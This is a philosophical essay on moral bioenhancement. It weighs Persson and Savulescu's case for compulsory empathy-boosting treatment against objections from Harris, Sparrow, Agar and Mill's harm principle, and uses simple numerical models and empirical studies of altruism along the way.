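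In 2018 Kahane, Everett and several colleagues published the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire that measures two attitudes separately. The first is acceptance of instrumental harm, which means harming some people as a means to a greater benefit for others. Respondents consider, for instance, whether torturing an innocent person could be permissible if it would prevent a bomb from killing hundreds. The second is impartial beneficence, which means helping people according to need and benefit without favouring those close to oneself. Here respondents consider whether morality requires people to give a spare kidney to a stranger who needs one.

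Among ordinary people, support for impartial beneficence was largely independent of acceptance of instrumental harm. People with more concern for others were more in favour of impartial beneficence and less willing to accept instrumental harm, while people with more psychopathic traits were more willing to accept it. Among moral philosophers, however, people who held one attitude tended to hold the other.

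A simple model shows how this could happen. Let c be how much a stranger's life matters to someone, and let h be how strongly that person recoils from killing with their own hands. Pushing the man saves a net four lives, so the person approves of it if

4c > h

Suppose the same person thinks people should give up a month's pay to save a stranger whenever c is more than 2.

| Kind of person | c | h | Approves of pushing? | Approves of giving? |
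|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callous | 1 | 1 | Yes, 4 > 1 | No |
| Tender-hearted | 4 | 30 | No, 16 < 30 | Yes |
| Squeamish but indifferent to strangers | 1 | 30 | No, 4 < 30 | No |
| Convinced utilitarian who disregards the aversion | 4 | 0 | Yes, 16 > 0 | Yes |

The callous person and the utilitarian give the same answer about the footbridge for nearly opposite reasons. The callous person has little concern for the five but even less reluctance to kill the one. Approving of giving, however, requires concern for strangers, and a lack of reluctance to kill can't make up for a lack of concern. So low concern can predict acceptance of instrumental harm without predicting impartial beneficence. In a population with all four kinds of people, the two attitudes can be unrelated. Philosophers know that utilitarianism links the two attitudes, so they may be more likely to accept both or reject both.

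The model also shows that greater concern for everyone should make people more willing to push, since there are five people on the track. If concerned people are in fact less willing, their concern is probably not spread equally. The man on the bridge is within reach, and they would have to put their hands on his back. Sheri was similarly the only child on the list whose voice the students had heard. The same kind of feeling may therefore protect one man's right to life and lead someone to ignore the rights of forty sick children. If we increased it in everybody, we might get more gifts to charity and fewer people willing to push, but also more queue-jumping. (The philosopher Nicholas Agar has warned that strengthening one part of our moral psychology without the others could make us worse.)

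### Kidney donors and effective altruists

In *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026) studied people who had made real sacrifices for strangers. They compared 119 effective altruists, 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger, and 176 members of the public. The effective altruists said they gave 15.6 per cent of their income to charity, the organ donors 10.5 per cent and the members of the public 3.7 per cent.

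The organ donors had more concern for others than the general public did. The effective altruists did not, and they were worse at recognising emotions in written statements but better on tests of reasoning. Yet when dividing money between more and less effective charities, both groups chose the effective ones more often than the general public did, although the organ donors said they cared less about effectiveness than the general public. It seems that people can come to give impartially mainly through concern or mainly through reasoning.

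Law and colleagues also found that, within each of the three groups, people with higher empathy scores were more in favour of helping others regardless of how close they were. Among both the effective altruists and the organ donors, people who scored higher on empathy were more likely to choose effective charities, as were people who scored higher on reasoning. People with higher overall empathy scores did not do significantly worse on any of the researchers' measures of altruism. These are correlations, some from a small group of donors, and they don't show that making an ordinary person more empathic would make that person more impartial.

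Law and colleagues take these results as evidence against Bloom and Prinz, but the study's overall empathy score combines concern for others, an absence of psychopathic traits and the ability to identify one's own emotions. It does not measure how far people share others' feelings. Someone could score highly on all three components while staying calm at a friend's bedside, as Bloom recommends. The results are good evidence that a concerned person can also be impartial, which Persson and Savulescu doubted would be easy, but much weaker evidence that feeling another person's pain helps.

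Reasoning also had a drawback. Effective altruists who scored higher for reasoning gave a smaller share of their income to charity and volunteered less, and members of the public who scored higher also gave a smaller share. Law and colleagues suggest that such people may think more about what else they could do with the money. They may have been saving it for a better cause, or they may have been better at justifying keeping it.

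## Whether moral feeling may be made compulsory

The effective altruists and the organ donors chose to help strangers. Persson and Savulescu fear that humanity may not survive unless more people become as considerate, and they doubt that enough will do so voluntarily. In 2008 they argued that if anyone develops safe and effective moral bioenhancement, there are strong reasons to make its use obligatory. No such treatment exists, so the debate is mostly about whether a government could be entitled to impose one.

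### The argument from catastrophe

The argument began as five claims in the 2008 paper. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, later said more about human psychology. With that included, it runs roughly as follows:

1. It is much easier to do great harm than to do equally great good.
2. Scientific progress gives ever smaller groups, and in the end single individuals, the means to kill millions.
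3. In a population of billions, some people are bound to want to use those means.
4. Human moral feelings evolved in small groups with simple tools, and people who know what is right often lack the motivation to do it.
5. Education has improved people's morals much more slowly than technology has increased their power.
6. So we should look for biological ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, alongside other methods.
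7. If we find a safe and effective one, everyone should have to use it.

In support of step 1, Persson and Savulescu point out that most drivers could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if anyone removes a single card. The philosopher John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, had called the claim absurd. He cited Jasper Schuringa, who in 2009 overpowered a fellow airline passenger trying to blow up a plane with 290 people on board. But Schuringa could save them only because somebody else had put them in danger, and such opportunities are rare. Persson and Savulescu have the stronger argument here, but it settles little, because even where killing is easy, people can be fairly safe if few try it and others can usually stop them.

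Step 3 matters more. Suppose that one person in ten million would release a deadly germ if he could. In a world of 8 billion, there are 800 such people. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in any year, the chance that at least one succeeds within ten years is

1 − (0.9999)⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

If a treatment reduced the number of such people to 80, the chance would fall to about 8 per cent, and it would take a century to climb back to 55. Harris complains that moral enhancement could only reduce the danger, not remove it, but a reduction on this scale would be worth a great deal. However, anything else that made each attempt ten times less likely to succeed would be worth just as much. Guarding the remaining stocks of smallpox more closely or making vaccines faster might do this. These measures would also help against careless people, whom Harris thinks at least as dangerous as wicked ones.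 Persson and Savulescu agree that carelessness is a problem. They claim only that the danger will remain unless people become morally better, but the figures are no reason to single out that remedy.

Steps 4 and 5 are also open to dispute. Persson and Savulescu suggest that people have improved little since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates. Harris answers that education, public disapproval and law have greatly reduced racism in a hundred years. Persson and Savulescu reply that hatred can return when conditions get worse, as it did in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. But they also quote Steven Pinker's estimate that the wars of the twentieth century would have killed two billion people, instead of 100 million, if they had been as deadly as those of a typical tribal society. This twentyfold reduction happened without any drugs. People's motives may have changed less than their behaviour, but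 the argument is about preventing deaths. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* assumes that traditional methods are not enough on their own, in order to ask whether biological moral enhancement should be compulsory for everyone.

As evidence that altruism has a biological basis, Persson and Savulescu cite similarities between identical twins and research suggesting that women are on average more empathic than men. They propose making men more like women in this respect, or more precisely, more like the men who already resemble women in this way. Upbringing might explain part of the difference between the sexes, and even if a trait is strongly inherited, there may be no drug that can safely change it. They admit that suitable techniques "are not imminent", and the disappointing trials of oxytocin support this.

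### The freedom to fall

Harris's best-known objection draws on *Paradise Lost*, in which Milton's God says that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris takes this to mean that even God could not have both made wrongdoing impossible and left people free. On this view, people must be able to choose whether to do what they know is good, since "there is no virtue in doing what you must".

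Persson and Savulescu answer with a dilemma. If people can act freely even when earlier causes fully determine what they do, a drug can be one of those causes without making anyone less free. If a choice is free only when nothing fully determines it, no drug can fully determine a free choice, and people's freedom limits what the drug can do. But the same dilemma would show that hypnosis never reduces anyone's freedom. On any sensible view, some causes take away freedom and others don't, and we need to know which kind a drug is.

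A better argument for moral enhancement compares enhanced people with good people. An honest cashier who could never bring herself to rob the till is no less free than a thief. Diéguez and Véliz, in *Would Moral Enhancement Limit Freedom?*, add that education, better living conditions and legal reform have made murder much rarer in Europe over the centuries. Most Europeans are now very unlikely to commit murder, but nobody thinks they have lost their freedom.

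Harris later allowed that some kinds of moral bioenhancement would leave room for freedom, and directed his objection at treatments that change attitudes while bypassing reasoning. Diéguez and Véliz discuss an experiment published by Roberta Sellaro and colleagues in 2015, in which a weak electric current through the front of the brain reduced bias in 60 Dutch students' responses to Moroccan names. The current bypassed the students' reasoning, but Diéguez and Véliz think it gave them more control over reactions they might not have wanted. One small study of responses to names is weak evidence of how treated people would behave, but it does suggest that a treatment can bypass someone's reasoning without working against it. However, a student who was content with his prejudices would not have had that reason to welcome the current, and a compulsory programme would be aimed mainly at people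 like him.

Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, say they want people to feel more sympathy only where there is reason for it. A drug that made people more sympathetic whatever was happening would not meet this aim. The requirement is demanding because the drug would have to leave a man's judgement intact and work through it, so that he felt more for a beggar who was really hungry but no more for one who was acting.

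### The God Machine

In a 2012 paper, Savulescu and Persson imagined the God Machine, a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts, to test whether the freedom to do wrong is worth keeping. If someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, the machine changes his mind or makes him forget the idea, so quickly that he doesn't notice. It doesn't prevent petty theft, because interference is bad in itself and only preventing a much greater evil can justify it.

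The idea goes back to a 1969 example by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Jones decides to shoot Smith. Black also wants Smith dead and has secretly arranged to manipulate Jones if he hesitates. Jones shoots without hesitating, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he still seems fully responsible. Persson and Savulescu apply the same reasoning to praise. A man who considers murder and rejects it for ordinary moral reasons deserves as much credit with an idle God Machine as he would without one.

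Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, replies that a person can lose a freedom without trying to use it. If officials have cancelled your passport without telling you, you are not free to leave the country, even if you never travel. Similarly, someone with a terminal illness who keeps a lethal dose of painkillers in case life becomes unbearable has lost a freedom if the machine has swapped them for sugar pills.

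The two sides are partly talking about different things, responsibility and liberty. John Locke described a man who stays in a room because he likes the company, not knowing that the door is locked. He stays voluntarily, but he is not at liberty to go. Frankfurt's case shows at most that people can be responsible for what they do when they had no alternative, not that they lose nothing when someone removes the alternative. Persson and Savulescu partly concede this by calling the machine's interference bad in itself.

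*Objections to the God machine thought experiment* points out that people seem unable to give one another, or themselves, justified credit for not committing terrible crimes. If Viktor has hated his brother for years but never harmed him, neither of them can tell, with the machine running, whether Viktor has been restraining himself or has repeatedly decided to commit murder and then forgotten.

The strongest argument for the machine is that it would spare victims. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes Savulescu and Persson's remark that the law already forbids serious crime, and that any further loss of freedom "would be outweighed" by the absence of victims. Persson and Savulescu also borrow from Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who asks why a child should be tortured so that mankind can know good and evil. Harris's defence of the freedom to fall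 looks weak here, because the child suffers for a freedom that someone else enjoys. The philosopher John Danaher has suggested that moral freedom may work like a catalyst, making good things better and bad things worse, rather than being good in itself. If so, the torturer's freedom is not worth saving, though Viktor's might be if he really has been restraining himself.

However, none of this supports making people more empathic. The God Machine improves nobody's motives, which is why, by 2016, Persson and Savulescu said it doesn't count as moral enhancement. Viktor may hate his brother as much as ever. Harris noticed that they had moved from wanting an enhancement strong enough to ensure that nobody would cause a catastrophe, in 2008, to writing of improving motivation. More sympathy cannot guarantee that nobody will cause a catastrophe, and a machine that could guarantee it would not need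 to make anyone more sympathetic.

### Living at someone else's mercy

Robert Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, thinks the arguments about free will overlook a political problem. He borrows an example from Philip Pettit, a political philosopher who defines freedom as not being dominated by anyone. A slave has a kind master who could interfere in everything he does but happens to leave him alone. Most of us think the slave is still not free. In Sparrow's view, the God Machine's subjects are in the same position, because whatever can change their minds about murder could also change their minds about anything else.

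Governments already have frightening powers. A state that can imprison murderers could imprison anyone, but we don't usually conclude that all its citizens are slaves. Their freedom depends on whether they can control that power. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the machine and decide borderline cases. But they would put some acts on a permanent list, and the machine would stop members of the assembly from voting to change it. They defend this by recalling how Hitler came to power. The restriction may prevent a terrible vote, but it would also prevent any vote to correct a mistake in the list.

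Sparrow also denies that bioenhancement is just a faster kind of moral education. A teacher speaks to a child as someone who could in principle reply, and so owes the child reasons, whereas someone who drugs another person treats that person as an object to adjust, and the only question is whether the adjustment works. Sparrow holds that this difference affects people's freedom even if a lesson and a drug leave exactly the same traces in the brain.

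Real upbringing is less respectful than that. Sparrow concedes in a note that it may involve brute conditioning, and parents can do little reasoning with a two-year-old. But children can later question what they were taught, which supports his view. A man brought up to feel guilty about working on a Sunday can ask his parents why, find their answer weak and, as Mill expected, in time stop feeling guilty. If a daily pill produced the guilt, he could find the reasons just as weak and still feel guilty after the next dose.

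A government would also have to decide which moral traits the pill should strengthen. Altruism and a sense of justice conflict whenever a judge feels sorry for a guilty defendant, so someone would have to set the balance between them. Sparrow objects that the state would then be imposing one contested ideal of a good person on everyone. *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* found that more than a decade of debate among specialists had produced "virtually no consensus about any aspect" of the subject, including what should count as moral improvement.

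*Moral enhancement won't work* (Oxford Uehiro Centre, 2014) adds the objection that if people are as morally defective as Persson and Savulescu believe, defective people will design the programme. On its own, this objection would also rule out criminal law, which defective people write too. But people can hate a bad law while they obey it, and their hatred often leads to its repeal. A bad enhancement programme might be harder to end, because it could make people fond of it.

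Sparrow expects dictators to exploit the science even if it is bogus, by announcing that tests show them to be morally superior. He thinks moral enhancement is too dangerous to try without educated citizens who respect one another's rights, and probably unnecessary with them. He would rather reduce inequality and remove the institutional rewards for selfishness. His argument is persuasive about war and climate change, which involve whole societies, but less so about the 800 people with the germ, since even a well-run democracy might contain a few of them.

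### Volunteers and payments

Vojin Rakić agrees with Persson and Savulescu that knowing what is right is often not enough to make people do it, and that biological means may be needed. But he wants people to choose the treatment for themselves. If they do, he argues, it will not curtail their freedom. Sparrow likewise accepts that someone who takes a pill to control his temper is carrying out his own wishes, much as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast.

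A voluntary programme avoids most of the objections about power, but it does little to reduce the risk behind the argument from catastrophe. Suppose nine-tenths of the world's people take the drug and it works perfectly. If the 800 people who want to release the germ are all among those who decline, the chance of disaster within ten years is still 55 per cent. A voluntary vaccine can protect people who refuse it, because an infection dies out when too few people can catch it. The drug doesn't offer this kind of protection, because a person can want to release a germ without catching that desire from anyone else. A voluntary programme is therefore nearly useless against the danger that makes the problem urgent, which is that a few people could kill millions.

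The government could offer people money to become more empathetic. The bioethicist Sarah Carter has argued against this, although she doesn't think payment is necessarily coercive. She worries that people regard traits such as empathy as fundamental to who they are, and may find it outrageous to put a price on them. Outrage alone is weak evidence of wrongdoing, since life insurance once outraged people too. A more practical objection is that a payment of £500 would attract people who needed the money, including many poor people of ordinary decency, but hardly anyone who was planning a massacre.

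### More feeling in the wrong proportions

Even if a treatment reached everyone, it could make people more dangerous. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* warns that improving empathy may make people treat members of their own group better and retaliate more harshly against outsiders. Suppose a man's distress at an injury to his own side has strength 10, and his distress at hurting the other side has strength 2. The difference of 8 pushes him towards revenge, but habit and fear of the law hold him back with strength 10. A drug that doubles his empathy raises the figures to 20 and 4. The difference is now 16, so he retaliates, even though he is no more biased than before and cares more about his enemies.

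People also need to be able to limit their empathy. A nurse who has just lost one patient has to concentrate on the next. Persson and Savulescu's own remedy for bias, reflective empathy, depends on deciding whose feelings to imagine and for how long. A drug that made every sight of pain equally hard to ignore would strengthen empathy but make it harder to direct.

They could answer that this is why they want to strengthen the sense of justice too. Agar doubts that biological methods would keep the two in balance. He argues that when people improve through long reflection, their moral feelings and judgements tend to adjust to one another. Drugs are more likely to strengthen only some of the things that contribute to moral judgement. People might then reason worse about morality than they do now, and Agar has written of a "utilitarian catastrophe".

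The earlier footbridge model shows how greater concern for strangers might lead someone to kill. The tender-hearted person refused to push the man because her aversion to killing, set at 30, outweighed the value she placed on the lives saved, set at 16. If a treatment doubles her concern for strangers and leaves the aversion alone, those lives are worth 32 to her, and she pushes him. A convinced act utilitarian may see nothing wrong with that if four more people really do survive. But the same increase in concern would also make someone readier to kill if she wrongly believed that doing so would save thousands.

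Agar's argument assumes that people's current balance is worth protecting. But that balance did not evolve for our moral benefit, and a change that looks lopsided might correct an existing fault, as it would in someone with almost no concern for others. So the danger of imbalance doesn't rule out every treatment, but it is a much better argument against giving everyone the same one, because a dose that helped a callous person might ruin a tender-hearted person's judgement.

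### Mill's harm principle

Sparrow notes that Savulescu and Persson appeal to Mill because he allowed restrictions on liberty that protect other people. In *On Liberty*, Mill held that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. The adult's own good, physical or moral, is not a sufficient reason. This rules out a compulsory drug that merely made people nobler. Persson and Savulescu's version passes this first test because its purpose is to stop people from killing one another.

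Mill lists "liberty of thought and feeling" among the first liberties that his harm principle protects. He still described cruelty, malice and envy as immoral dispositions, and thought that others could properly disapprove of them, even to the point of abhorrence. Disapproval gives a cruel person a reason to change without forcing him to.

Letting the state lock a man up for what he does, but not treat the feelings that make him do it, might seem arbitrary. Mill allowed society to act against a definite risk of harm as well as against harm itself. For example, he thought the law could forbid a man who had committed violence while drunk from drinking, although it should leave other drinkers alone. This restriction rests on what the man has already done, and it controls whether he drinks without trying to cure him of wanting to.

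Compulsory enhancement for everyone would fail this test by a wide margin. If one person in ten million would release the germ, that is also the chance that a citizen about whom we know nothing else would do so. The state would have to alter the feelings of about ten million people to reach each dangerous one. Mill warned that governments are much more likely to abuse their power to prevent crimes than their power to punish them, because almost any freedom makes some crime easier.

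A defender of the programme could point out that Mill let society compel people to do some things for others, such as giving evidence in court and taking a fair share in the common defence. Swallowing a safe pill is also less trouble than fighting in a war. But the pill is meant to change feelings such as resentment, while a conscript can still think the war is a mistake, resent every day of it and campaign to end it when he gets home.

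The hardest cases are people who have already done serious harm. Persson and Savulescu discuss hormonal castration, which reduces the sex drive of paedophiles and so the risk that they will abuse children. They deny that it reduces such a man's freedom, since it only weakens a desire he is not legally free to act on. This argument is incomplete, because they also mention as a drawback that it takes away all his enjoyment of sex. If he has abused children, the state may certainly keep him away from children. It could offer him treatment as an alternative to years of confinement, though the patients at Oak Ridge learned that a choice may be worth little when release depends on it.

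If he refuses, the harm principle gives no clear answer, because it covers when society may use force but not which kinds. Although a drug might restrict his life less than a cell would, confinement already protects other people, so the state needs a further reason to change what he feels. Saving the cost of a prison place would be a poor reason. A better one would be that he kept attacking other prisoners and nothing else had stopped him.

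The principle also covers only adults. Mill thought that society had complete power over people while they were children, and ought to use it to make them capable of rational conduct. So he accepted some attempts to shape feelings, such as parents teaching a child to mind when others are hurt. But he called a general state education "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another", and a state that chose children's genes or dosed their milk could do this more reliably. His objection to such moulding fits his demand, against Comte, that altruism beyond duty should be spontaneous.

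Mill defends liberty on grounds of utility, so he cannot treat any liberty as beyond question. If we knew that humanity would die out without the drug, that the drug would save it, and that nothing gentler could, he would have had trouble defending anyone's right to refuse. He allowed people to kidnap a doctor to save one patient. But the kidnappers know that the patient is dying and that the doctor can treat him. A government that proposed to change everyone's feelings would be guessing about the danger, the drug and the alternatives. If it guarded its laboratories instead, it might still be guessing, but the people it searched could complain, and people whose feelings it had changed might not be able to.
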